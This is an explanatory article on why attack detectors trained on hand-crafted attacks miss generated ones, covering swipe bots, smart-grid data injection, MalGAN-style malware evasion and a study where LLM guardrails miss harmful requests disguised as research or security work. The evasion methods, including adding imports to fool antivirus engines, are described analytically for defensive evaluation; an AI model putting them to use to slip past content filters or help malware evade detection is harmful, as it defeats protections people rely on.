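# Why detectors trained on hand-crafted attacks miss generated attacks, and what adversarial training changes

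## Detectors, hand-crafted attacks and generated attacks

In computer security, a detector is a classifier that labels an input as an attack or as legitimate. Antivirus software uses detectors to find malware, websites use them to find bots, and electricity companies use them to find customers who tamper with their meters. A filter that blocks harmful requests to a language model is also a detector. Many detectors learn from examples. The legitimate examples are usually real, but the attacks are often hand-crafted, meaning that someone wrote a rule, template or formula to produce them. Generated attacks come from a generative model, which has learned from data how to produce new samples. A detector that catches nearly all the hand-crafted attacks in its test set can still miss generated ones. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer also trains the detector on attacks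 made to fool it, labeled as attacks.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector works on features, which are numbers computed from an object such as a program or a finger movement. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) represents a program by 160 features, each of which is 1 if the program calls a particular system function and 0 if it does not.

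The detector computes a score from the features and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. *Lightweight LSTM Model for Energy Theft Detection via Input Data Reduction* (Collier and Guha, 2025) describes a simple example. A neural network takes 72 hourly readings from one household's electricity meter and gives each hour a probability of theft. The highest of these probabilities is the score, and the system flags the meter if the score is above 0.5. The threshold could be set differently. In *GenAI-FDIA*, a study of falsified measurements in power grids, Razzaque and Hira (2026) set their thresholds at the 95th percentile of the scores on calibration data, before looking at any attack, so about one calibration input in twenty scores above the threshold.

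Two rates describe how well a detector performs at a given threshold. The detection rate, which malware researchers also call the true positive rate, is the share of attacks it flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs it flags. Names vary between fields. *Deep Recurrent Electricity Theft Detection in AMI Networks* (2018) uses "false acceptance" for flagging an honest customer, whereas in biometrics the term usually means an impostor got in.

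Suppose that somebody tests a detector on 200 attacks and 1,000 legitimate inputs and tries three thresholds (the counts are invented):

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Legitimate inputs flagged | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 140 | 60 | 10 | 70% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 50 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 184 | 16 | 80 | 92% | 8% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 180 of the 200 attacks (90%) and 50 of the 1,000 legitimate inputs (5%). A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more missed attacks. At 0.4, the detector misses 16 of the 200 attacks and flags 80 of the 1,000 legitimate inputs. Both error rates are 8%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate. It is zero for a detector that separates the classes perfectly and 50% for one that guesses at random.

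Each rate refers to one class only, because accuracy over both classes can be misleading. A program that never flagged anything would label 1,000 of these 1,200 inputs correctly, an accuracy of 83%, but would catch no attacks. The mix of inputs in real use also differs from the mix in a test. If there were one attack for every 1,000 legitimate inputs, the detector at threshold 0.5 would raise more than 50 false alarms for each attack it caught.

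The equal error rate can be low even for an attack that a deployed detector always misses. It is computed at a threshold chosen separately for each kind of attack, using the test attacks themselves, while a deployed detector keeps its threshold fixed. If a new attack always scored 0.45, the detector in the table would miss every instance of it at threshold 0.5, yet the equal error rate on that attack would be between 5% and 8%.

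### One-class and two-class detectors

A one-class detector learns only from legitimate data and flags whatever looks unusual, while a two-class detector also learns from attacks. In *BeCAPTCHA*, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020) trained both kinds to tell people from bots by how they swipe on a smartphone screen. Their one-class detector learned from human swipes alone and treated bots as abnormal human behaviour. Their two-class detector, which they call "multiclass", also learned from bot swipes.

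Attack examples help a two-class detector find the features that distinguish the two classes and ignore the rest. But the training data determine its boundary only where there are examples, so the detector depends heavily on which attacks are chosen. A one-class detector does not depend on that choice, but it has no information about which departures from normal are suspicious. It also misses any attack whose features stay within the normal range, both individually and in combination.

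### Where hand-crafted attacks come from

Data on real attacks is hard to get. In the systematic review *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) observe that the most important attacks often have the least reliable training data. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that real bot traffic with trustworthy labels is hard to obtain at scale. The meter readings Collier and Guha used contained no labelled thefts. Razzaque and Hira point out that real attacks on power grids are rare and concealed, and that test-bed experiments cover only a small fraction of possible attacks.

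A hand-written rule can produce many attack examples with almost no effort. Collier and Guha took readings that involved no theft and altered them using six published methods of simulating theft, such as setting some readings to zero or reducing the reported consumption by a fraction. Choudhary and colleagues drew the features of their bots from normal distributions. Their "scripted" bots' clicks last 50 milliseconds on average, compared with 110 for people, and their cursor movements have an average efficiency of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for people. In recommender systems, an attacker injects fake user profiles to promote a product, and the standard rule for creating them is the "average attack". *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes this attack as giving the target item the highest rating in each fake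 profile and giving a random set of other items an average rating.

The rule's outputs also need no manual labeling, because every one is known to be an attack. The rule can even produce too many attacks for a balanced dataset. In *Deep Recurrent Electricity Theft Detection in AMI Networks*, malicious samples outnumber honest ones six to one, so the researchers created extra honest samples to restore the balance.

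The swipe bot of Acien and colleagues is a complete example of such a rule. They collected human data from 600 people who, among other tasks, dragged a "Next" button to the right. Most of these swipes were close to straight, so the researchers wrote a bot that draws straight lines. It draws the length, angle and duration of each swipe from distributions fitted to the human data, and spaces the points along the line logarithmically to imitate how a finger accelerates at the start. For the phone's accelerometer, it generates random numbers with a realistic mean and spread.

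The rule imitates human swipes carefully, but it gives one feature the same value every time. Acien and colleagues describe a swipe by six touch features. One of them, move efficiency, is the ratio between the length of the path and the straight distance between its ends. The rule produces perfectly straight swipes, so this ratio is always exactly 1. Human swipes are nearly straight, but their ratio varies. Acien and colleagues later compare the rule-based swipes with others from a trained generator.

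### Generative adversarial networks

A generator is the model that produces generated attacks, and in much of this literature it is half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), introduced the design. It has two neural networks, a generator G and a discriminator D, with one objective between them:

$$\min_G \max_D V, \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

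Here x is a real sample, z is random noise, E is an average over x or z, G(z) is the artificial sample that the generator makes from the noise, and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. The discriminator raises V by giving real samples high probabilities and artificial ones low probabilities, while the generator lowers V by producing samples that the discriminator rates as probably real. Training alternates between the two networks. In practice the generator often maximises log D(G(z)) instead, because early in training the discriminator gives its poor samples probabilities so close to zero that the original formula provides almost no gradient. In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, training ends when the artificial samples follow the same distribution as the real ones and D equals 1/2 everywhere, but this result is not guaranteed for networks of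 finite size.

### Three kinds of generated attack

The formula does not specify what the "real" data are, and it contains no deployed detector. *EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the discriminator differs from a detector because it learns to tell real samples from generated ones, rather than attacks from safe activity. The meaning of "GAN-generated attack" therefore depends on which data the generator learned from and whether a detector was used in its training.

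An *imitation attack* comes from a generator that learned to copy legitimate data without feedback from the detector. The GAN swipes of Acien and colleagues are an example, since their generator learned from more than 10,000 human samples. The fake profiles of Lin and colleagues are another. Their method keeps a sample of a real user's ratings and uses a generator to fill in ratings for items that the attacker has selected. The discriminator acts as a defender during training, but it is part of the GAN, not the detector that a shop would run. The generator need not be a GAN. In *DMTG*, Liu and Cui (2024) produce human-like mouse paths with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data by removing the noise step by step.

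A *detector-trained attack* comes from a generator that learned from the detector's answers. Hu and Tan's generator changes the features of a real malware program until the program looks harmless. Their attacker knows which features the detector uses and can submit programs to it, but cannot look inside. Hu and Tan call this a black-box attack. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses that term for an attacker who can query the model but knows nothing else about it, and lists knowledge of the features as a common assumption of "gray-box" attacks. The detector's answers alone provide no gradient, so the attacker trains a substitute detector to copy those answers and trains the generator against the substitute.

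An *attack variant* is a new example of a known attack type, produced by a generator trained on known attacks. Variants are usually used as training data. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues work on attacks such as Spectre, which exploit a processor's internal optimisations to leak secrets. Their generator takes noise and the name of an attack type, and produces a vector of readings for 145 hardware counters. To check that a new sample still belongs to its type, they compare which pairs of counters rise together in the sample and in the original attack.

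Razzaque and Hira's power-grid attacks are also variants. A grid operator estimates the state of the network, x, from measurements z = Hx + noise, and raises an alarm if the measurements fit the estimate badly. An attacker who adds c = Hδ to the measurements shifts the estimate by δ without changing the fit. Razzaque and Hira train 20 generator designs, including GANs, variational autoencoders, normalising flows and diffusion models, to produce attacks of this kind.

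A miss means something different for each of the three kinds of attack. The maker of an imitation attack doesn't search for the detector's weak spots, so a miss means that the attack was too close to legitimate data on the features the detector uses. Missing a detector-trained attack shows that someone with access to the detector's outputs can find a weakness in it, but this is weaker evidence about attackers without that access. Missing an attack variant means that the detector has learned the known attacks too narrowly.

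Some cases are hard to classify. The discriminator of Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues has the same architecture as their detector, and they want samples that are hard to distinguish from harmless programs. The samples still count as variants because the generator's feedback comes from a comparison with real attacks of a named type, not from the deployed detector's classifications. Published papers are often less specific about the threat. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues reviewed 200 publications on GAN-based detection and found that the main threat was general or unspecified in 179 of them.

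### Feature space, problem space and adversarial training

The problem space contains the real objects, such as files, network traffic or text, and the feature space contains the numbers that the detector takes as input. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write the step from the first to the second as a function φ that turns an object z into a feature vector x = φ(z). For software there is typically no way to reverse φ, so a feature vector that fools a detector need not correspond to any working program. Hu and Tan let their generator add function calls to malware but never remove them, since a program that loses a call it needs may stop working. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues see the difficulty of reversing φ as an advantage, because they can share their counter readings with other defenders and an attacker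 cannot turn the readings back into attack code.

NIST describes adversarial training as repeatedly generating attacks while the detector trains and adding them to the training data with their correct labels. Much of the work on security detectors uses the term for a simpler method, retraining the detector once on a fixed set of attacks. With either method, the developer also needs to measure clean performance and performance against adaptive attacks. Clean performance is how well the detector does on ordinary test data that hasn't been altered to fool it. An adaptive attack is one designed or retrained against the defended detector itself.

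## Testing a detector on attacks it was not trained on

A high detection rate on the attacks in a detector's training data is weak evidence that it will catch other attacks. To measure how well detection carries over, a developer needs attacks from at least two sources, such as a hand-written rule and a generator, and must keep one source out of training. Testing every combination of sources produces a train-test matrix, with a row for each training source and a column for each test source.

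### Filling in the matrix

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the legitimate data into training, calibration and test sets, and split the attacks from each source into training and test sets. Everything from one person, household or program goes into the same set. Otherwise the detector may do well on the test only because it has already seen the same individuals.
2. Train one detector on each source of attacks. All the detectors use the same design, the same legitimate data and the same number of attacks, so that they differ only in where their attacks came from.
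3. Set each detector's threshold so that it flags a fixed share of the legitimate calibration inputs, such as 1% or 5%. This step uses no attacks.
4. Run every detector on the test attacks from every source without moving the threshold, and enter the detection rates in the matrix. Then measure the false positive rate again on the legitimate test data, because it can differ from the target.

Detection rates can be compared only at the same false positive rate. Fixing the threshold in advance also matches real use, because nobody can tune a threshold on an attack that hasn't appeared yet.

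The cells on the diagonal show how well a detector catches the kind of attack it was trained on, and the other cells show how well it catches held-out attacks. Comparing cells down a column is better than comparing them along a row, because every detector in a column is tested on the same attack. Suppose a detector trained on attack A catches 99% of A and 80% of B. If a detector trained on B also catches only 80% of B, then the 19-point gap arises because B is harder to detect, and leaving B out of training did not lower the detection rate.

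A row for a one-class detector is worth adding as a baseline for measuring how much training on attack examples helps. Another useful row is for a detector trained on every source except the one in the column, which comes closest to the situation of a developer who trains on all the known attacks and then meets a new one.

### Human and fake swipes

An early study with enough results to fill a small matrix is the 2020 work on smartphone swipes by Acien and colleagues. They generated 12,000 fake swipes with their straight-line rule and their GAN, and used a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the widest margin between two classes. It received the six touch features and four summary statistics for each of the accelerometer's three axes. They trained it on a random 70% of the samples, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results of five repetitions. These are the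 equal error rates:

| Attacks in training | Tested on hand-crafted swipes | Tested on GAN swipes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted | 0% | 10.1% |
| GAN | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| None (one-class) | 0% | 23.2% |

In the right-hand column, the error on GAN swipes rises from 0.8% to 10.1% when the detector is trained on hand-crafted swipes instead. We would expect this if generated attacks are more realistic than hand-crafted ones. But in the other column, a detector trained on GAN swipes also does worse on hand-crafted swipes than the one-class detector, which is trained on no attacks. Its error is 7.2%, while the hand-crafted swipes are so crude that the one-class detector separates them from human swipes perfectly.

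Training on hand-crafted examples still helped against the generator, cutting the error on GAN swipes from 23.2% for the one-class detector to 10.1%. Acien and colleagues note that the cross-trained detectors classified about 90% of samples correctly.

The hand-crafted swipes were perfectly straight, so the distance between their endpoints always equalled the length of their path, which the study calls displacement. Acien and colleagues give this as the reason the one-class detector caught them so easily, but their other results suggest that it is only part of the reason. With the touch features alone, which include the ratio of these two lengths, the one-class detector had an error of 38.3% on hand-crafted swipes and 46.7% on GAN swipes, not much better than guessing. Its error on hand-crafted swipes fell to zero only when the accelerometer features were added, so the random numbers that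 stood in for the accelerometer signal must also have helped it detect them. The two-class detector had errors of only 2.2% and 4.1% with touch features alone, because it had examples of both classes from which to learn which features mattered.

The GAN swipes were smooth curves without the abrupt changes of direction that people make, and their distances and displacements matched the human data less well than those of the rule-based swipes did.

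These figures probably overstate the detectors' performance. A website that could accept only 1% false alarms, rather than 10.1%, would need a higher threshold and would miss at least as many fakes, possibly far more. The random split also put swipes from the same people in both the training and test sets, because there were far more swipes than people.

### Generated attacks that detectors catch

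The swipe study has only one attack generator, so it can't show whether generated attacks are hard to detect in general. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, November 2026) compares several. It tests eight attacks against ten detectors on a simulated power grid with 300 buses, the points where lines, power generators and customers connect. Each attack falsifies measurements to mislead the grid's operator about demand.

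The paper's own attack, PCGAN, is an imitation attack. The attacker has past readings from the sensors under their control, but no map of the grid and no access to the detectors. The attacker first uses regression to estimate how the power readings vary with the voltage readings, then trains a GAN's generator to make changes that fit these estimates and that the discriminator cannot tell from normal operation. The generator takes the current readings as input and keeps the altered ones within their historical range.

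On average, the detectors missed 84.28% of the PCGAN attacks. Islam and colleagues followed good practice by setting the thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on legitimate validation data and then measuring the rate again on the test data, where it averaged 5.36%.

Islam and colleagues trained each detector on labelled examples from all eight attack families, including PCGAN, so the 84.28% figure does not measure the effect of meeting an unfamiliar attack. PCGAN attacks were hard to detect even with those examples in training. The detectors' average AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random legitimate input, was 59.39%, barely above the 50% that guessing gives. Measuring how much worse detectors do on an attack they were not trained on would require a second set, trained only on the other seven families.

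Seven of the detectors are ordinary classifiers, including a random forest and several neural networks. The other three are "physics-informed", meaning they also receive features that measure how well the readings satisfy the equations of power flow. The table gives the share of attacks that each group missed, averaged over attackers who control 10%, 30%, 60% or all of the grid's 87 sensor sites.

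| Attack | How it changes the readings | Missed by ordinary detectors | Missed by physics-informed detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Multiplies them by a random factor | 75% | 4% |
| General | Shifts each by a random part of its historical range | 36% | 0% |
| Load redistribution | Moves reported power between buses, keeping the total | 7% | 0% |
| BIM | Follows the gradient of a detector that the attacker trained | 78% | 7% |
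| LSTMAE-GAN | GAN | 8% | 7% |
| FDICGAN | GAN | 0% | 0% |
| RL-iGAN | GAN | 4% | 1% |
| PCGAN | GAN with estimated power-flow relationships | 88% | 77% |

Three of the four GAN attacks did worse against the ordinary detectors than multiplying the readings by a random number. The detectors caught FDICGAN almost every time. RL-iGAN did best when the attacker controlled every sensor, but the ten detectors still missed only 11.71% of its attacks. Attacks produced by a generative model are therefore not necessarily evasive. FDICGAN and RL-iGAN both learn to produce realistic readings, but their generators don't use the current state of the grid, so the false readings may be realistic only for some other moment.

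The features also matter more than the source of the attack in much of this table. An ordinary graph convolutional network missed 89.75% of the random attacks. The physics-informed version was trained on the same attacks but missed only 5.07%, because its features made the random attacks visible.

Attack strength also complicates filling in a matrix. The general attack escaped the random forest 78.6% of the time when it used 10% of the sensors, but only 1.3% of the time when it used all of them. A weak attack may be easy to miss because it changes very little. Islam and colleagues therefore also measured damage, as the total error in the operator's estimate of demand at each bus, divided by total demand. PCGAN caused an average error of 22.31%. FDICGAN caused an average error of 190.20%, but the detectors caught it. When Islam and colleagues multiplied damage by the rate of evasion, PCGAN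 scored 18.69%. Although many random attacks got through, they did much less harm and scored only 3.12%.

Testing an attack against a single detector can also be misleading. Grid operators have long used statistical tests that check whether measurements are electrically consistent with each other. When RL-iGAN controlled every sensor, its attacks passed one such test 95.80% of the time, but the learned detectors caught nearly nine in ten of the same attacks.

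Recommender systems provide an older example of how much generators differ. Lin and colleagues tested their fake profiles, which they call AUSH, on film ratings from 943 people. An unsupervised detector, which looks for suspicious patterns without learning from labelled attacks, caught most of the hand-crafted profiles and did worst on AUSH. It had never trained on hand-crafted profiles, so this result, like PCGAN's, shows how hard the attack is to detect but does not measure a train-test gap.

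Lin and colleagues also compared fake users with real ones. For each film, they took the share of users in each group who gave each rating, or no rating, and added up the differences between the groups. Averaged over all films, this total was 0.012 for AUSH and between 0.055 and 0.080 for the four hand-crafted attacks. It was 0.113 and 0.116 for two general-purpose GANs that generated whole profiles from noise, so their profiles were less like those of real users than the hand-crafted ones were.

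Much of AUSH's realism comes from copying real users' ratings. In a profile of 94 ratings, 90 are copied unchanged from a real user, the generator supplies three, and the last is the maximum rating for the film the attacker wants to promote. A version with an ordinary neural network in place of the GAN also evaded the detector, although less consistently.

Generators have improved since then, at least at imitating people. Liu, Cui and colleagues found that detectors were on average 4.75% to 9.73% less accurate at recognising bots when the mouse paths came from their diffusion model than when they came from other generators. A matrix with a single "generated attacks" column would hide such differences, so each generator needs its own column.

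### New attacks that people wrote

A detector can also miss new attacks that don't come from a generator. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails, models that screen requests to a language model and flag the harmful ones. About 1,300 of the test prompts came from public datasets, and another 145 were written for the study. Most of the new prompts disguise a harmful request as professional work, such as academic research or a company's security review.

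The most accurate guardrail, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Two illustrations in the paper show a fall from 91% to 24%, but no guardrail in the results has that pair of scores. Young reports that every model did worse on unseen prompts and concludes that benchmark scores may be misleading.

These accuracies should be compared with care because they cover both harmful and harmless prompts, and the two sets contain them in different proportions. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A guardrail that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, a 31-point gap unrelated to the novelty of the new prompts.

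Young also reports each guardrail's accuracy on harmful prompts overall, which is enough to estimate detection rates for the two sets. The ranges below allow for anywhere from zero to ten correct answers on the harmless new prompts.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Detection rate, public prompts | Detection rate, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
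| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard do perform worse on the new set, losing roughly 40 to 60 points. LlamaGuard-3-8B catches about a fifth of harmful prompts in either set, and its accuracy falls only because the new set contains so few harmless prompts for it to get right. This is the practical reason to fill a matrix with detection rates at a fixed false positive rate rather than accuracies.

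It is harder to say why the better guardrails failed. They may have trained on the public prompts, which would have inflated their scores on them. They may have learned the style of the public prompts, which tend to ask for harmful things openly. Or the new prompts may be difficult for any guardrail. Young acknowledges that the data are not enough to distinguish contamination from a change of style, and that prompts written by the study's author may lean towards styles expected to succeed. Nobody trained a guardrail on the new prompts, so there is no diagonal cell to show how difficult they are.

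Some of the labels are debatable too. One "adversarial" prompt is from a customer asking for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Perhaps a shop's chatbot should refuse, but the request contains little that a guardrail against dangerous content should flag. Because there are only 145 new prompts, each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, though this is much smaller than the 57-point drop.

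Even with these reservations, the guardrail that did best on the public prompts missed about two thirds of the harmful new prompts, which people had written by hand. A large drop in detection on generated attacks therefore does not by itself show that the generator caused the drop. A fair test would compare generated attacks with new hand-crafted ones in a style the detector was not trained on.

### Detectors that transfer

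Some detectors work well on attacks they were not trained on. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for adversarial images, which are pictures with small changes that make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The detector reduces each picture to 51 numbers. Most describe the strength and direction of the picture's edges, nine describe its frequency spectrum, and one measures how far it lies from a reference set of normal pictures. A small classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the picture is adversarial.

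The attacks came from four sources. FGSM changes every pixel by one small step in the direction that most increases the image classifier's error, PGD repeats such steps, and C&W searches for a very small change that still fools the classifier. The fourth, DAmageNet, is a published collection of adversarial images. Each dataset contained 6,000 pictures, half of them normal.

Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when training and test attacks came from the same source, and between 86.17% and 99.6% when the test attacks came from a source not used in training. Half of the pictures in each set were normal, so these accuracies aren't distorted by a changing mix of normal and attack inputs, as the guardrail results are. Two older methods that Yang and colleagues tested in the same way averaged only about 83% to 86% accuracy on attacks from other sources.

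Detectors transferred better from C&W to PGD than from PGD to C&W. With XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, the detector trained on C&W scored 99.35% on PGD, almost the same as the 99.85% of a detector trained on PGD. The detector trained on PGD scored 91.60% on C&W, compared with 99.70% for a detector trained on C&W.

Much of that loss comes from the position of the threshold. The detector trained on PGD had an AUC of 99.80% on C&W, so it still gave nearly every attack a higher score than nearly every normal picture. The AUC even limits how many attacks it could miss at a given false positive rate. One minus the AUC is the miss rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, and the miss rate never rises as the threshold comes down. If m is the miss rate at a false positive rate of 5%, then

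$$0.05 \times m \le 1 - 0.998 = 0.002, \qquad \text{so } m \le 0.04.$$

If its threshold were set to wrongly flag 5% of normal pictures, the detector would therefore miss at most 4% of the C&W attacks. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see it drop eight points and might start collecting new training data, even though moving the threshold would recover most of the loss.

Yang and colleagues also tested the detector on images designed to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. The detector's accuracy rose from 86.82% for the smallest changes to the image to 98.20% when the changes could be any size. But they divided these images into training and test sets, so the detector may have been trained on this attack.

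The good transfer covers a fairly narrow range of attacks. FGSM, PGD and C&W all compute their changes from the gradients of an image classifier, so they are much more alike than a straight-line rule and a GAN, and none of them is a trained generator. They also aimed to fool image classifiers and took no account of FeatureLens. An attacker who knew about the 51 features could try to keep them normal while still fooling the classifier, but Yang and colleagues report no test of such an adaptive attack. They do mention that Carlini and Wagner had already got past several earlier detectors with attacks designed specifically to fool those detectors.

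## How an attack generator is trained against a detector

A generator that learns from a detector's outputs usually gets its gradients from a substitute detector. Hu and Tan introduced the best-known version of this method, MalGAN, in 2017. MalGAN is now a historical system and was tested on small, simple detectors, but later work still builds on its design. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025), for example, also uses a substitute detector and a generator that only adds features, and it also assumes the attacker knows what kind of features the real detector uses.

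### How MalGAN works

MalGAN's generator starts from the vector m of a real malware program's features, the ones and zeros that show which system functions it calls. It also receives a vector z of random numbers, which allows it to produce different versions of the same program. From these inputs, a small neural network computes a vector o, with a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. MalGAN rounds these numbers to get a vector o′ of suggested calls and combines it with the original:

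$$m' = m \;\text{OR}\; o'$$

The altered program makes every call the original made, plus any the generator suggested, so it keeps the calls the malware may need.

Suppose there are only five features, m = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), and the network outputs o = (0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7). Rounding gives o′ = (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), so the altered program is (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). It gains the second and fifth calls and keeps the first and fourth, although the network gave those two low values.

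Rounding leaves the network no gradient to train on, because a small change to the 0.9 would leave the rounded value at 1. During training, MalGAN therefore uses the unrounded version G(m, z) = max(m, o), which is (1, 0.9, 0.3, 1, 0.7) in this example. Gradients reach the network only through the features that the malware lacks, which are the only ones the network can change.

The substitute is a second neural network, S, which estimates the probability that the real detector would flag a program x. It trains on the generator's altered malware and on harmless programs that the attacker has collected. The labels are the real detector's answers, whether or not they are correct. Its loss is

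$$L_S = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{passed}}\big[\log(1 - S(x))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{flagged}}\big[\log S(x)\big]$$

where "passed" and "flagged" are the programs that the real detector labelled harmless and malicious. The loss is low when S agrees with the detector. The generator has a loss of its own, averaged over real malware and random noise:

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{m,z}\big[\log S(G(m, z))\big]$$

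Minimising it lowers the substitute's estimate that altered malware will be flagged.

In each training cycle, the generator alters a batch of malware, and the real detector labels the altered programs and a batch of harmless ones. Training then adjusts the substitute slightly to match the detector's labels more closely, and adjusts the generator slightly so that the substitute gives its programs lower scores.

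MalGAN's substitute network is trained only to predict the real detector's output, including on the unusual programs that the generator has started to produce. When altered malware gets past the real detector, the substitute learns to label it harmless too. The generator and substitute are therefore not opponents, unlike the two networks in an ordinary GAN.

### Results on six detectors

Hu and Tan downloaded 180,000 programs from a program-sharing website, about 30% of them malware, and described each by 160 features. They attacked six detectors: a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), a single decision tree, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a neural network, and a vote among these five. In one experiment the attacker and the detector trained on the same programs. In another they trained on separate portions of the collection. These are the detection rates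 on test malware:

| Detector | Same training data: before attack | Same training data: after attack | Different training data: before attack | Different training data: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38% | 0.19% | 94.95% | 0.80% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% | 0.16% | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 0.00% | 91.81% | 0.01% |
| Support vector machine | 93.13% | 0.00% | 92.78% | 0.00% |
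| Neural network | 94.89% | 0.00% | 94.40% | 0.00% |
| Vote | 95.64% | 0.00% | 94.45% | 0.00% |

The tree-based detectors caught slightly more than the others. Hu and Tan's explanation is that trees are harder for the substitute to copy, because it is a neural network and has a quite different structure.

Using different training data hardly helped the defender. Hu and Tan expect a real attack to fall between the two experiments, because attackers and antivirus companies both collect programs from public sources and their collections overlap. But the separate portions in this test came from one website, so they may be more alike than two independent collections would be. Hu and Tan also don't report false positive rates, so it is unclear how strict the detectors were. Retraining the random forest on the generated malware restored its detection rate, but only until Hu and Tan retrained the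 generator too.

### Is it the generator or the refitting?

Hu and Tan compared MalGAN with a gradient method that Grosse and colleagues designed for Android malware. This method works on one program at a time, without a generator. It repeatedly adds the feature most likely to change the label, based on the gradient, until the detector classifies the program as harmless or there are no features left to add.

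For this test, Hu and Tan fitted a substitute to the random forest once, using the original programs. The random forest still detected 90.96% of the altered test malware. They explain that after several additions the altered programs no longer resembled those the substitute had trained on, so it no longer predicted the random forest's classifications well.

They then refitted the substitute to the altered training programs at every step. On those programs, detection fell from 93.52% to 46.18%. On test programs it barely moved, ending at 90.12%. Putting the test results side by side shows which combination is missing:

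| Attack on the random forest | Substitute fitted once | Substitute refitted during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on each program | 90.96% detected | 90.12% detected |
| MalGAN's generator | Not tested | 0.19% detected |

The top row isolates the effect of refitting, since the search method and the detector stay the same. Refitting helped the search on the programs used for refitting, but not on new ones.

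The right-hand column compares a generator with a search, but the two differ in several ways. The generator can add many calls at once, while the search adds them one at a time. MalGAN also draws new noise for every batch, so its substitute trains on more varied programs. In addition, Hu and Tan kept the version of the generator that did best on validation data. They credit MalGAN's success to the neural network's greater capacity for complex changes. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this capacity from that of the other differences. The two figures in the headline contrast, 90.96% and 0.19%, come from different rows and different columns of the table, so the contrast mixes the effect of the generator with the effect of refitting.

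Two other studies provide evidence about the missing cell. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) trained a generator to alter images so that a classifier would mislabel them. Refitting the substitute made a large difference even with a generator. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on handwritten digits and 80% on small photographs when the researchers kept refitting the substitute, but only 30% and 10% when they fitted it once.

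But the substitute doesn't always need to be refitted while the generator trains. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) fitted a substitute to a malware detector once and then froze it, and the generator they trained against it worked well. However, their substitute had better information to learn from, because it saw the detector's probabilities for six categories of software, whereas MalGAN's had only a yes or no for each program.

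### From feature vectors to working files

MalGAN altered feature vectors, and Hu and Tan did not build or run the corresponding programs. They set no limit on how many calls the generator could add and did not report how many it added. A program that appears to use most of the 160 functions might be easy to spot by other means.

Dautartas and colleagues addressed both points. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns its input into a compact random code and then decodes it in the style of a chosen category. For each malware program, they chose the category of ordinary software it already resembled most, such as office or security tools. The generator then ranked the functions the program did not yet import, and the attack added a fixed number of the top-ranked ones.

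They compared this with two simple rules that added the same number of functions. One chose the most common functions in the target category, and the other chose at random. The detector caught 87.5% of the malware before any attack. These are the shares it caught afterwards:

| Functions added | Trained generator | Most common functions | Random functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
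| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

The generator was much better than the rule, but it needed dozens of additions to approach MalGAN's near-zero detection rates. With 50 additions, even the hand-written rule got half of the malware past the detector. These figures are averages, and results varied a lot between repetitions. With 20 additions, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over 20 repetitions, each testing only about 100 malware programs.

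Dautartas and colleagues also applied 50 additions to ten real malware files, in a way designed to keep the original functions working. They submitted the files to VirusTotal, which scans each file with about 70 antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, although the substitute had not been fitted to any of those engines. At least 12 engines still flagged each file. The researchers did not run a control with random additions to the same files, so some of the fall may have come from rebuilding the files rather than from the choice of functions.

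For some malware, a successful alteration may not exist. *Phantomware* (2026) defines V(m) as the set of all versions of a program m that still do what m was built to do. If the detector flags every member of V(m), no algorithm can find one that evades it. This argument shows only that such cases are possible, not how common they are.

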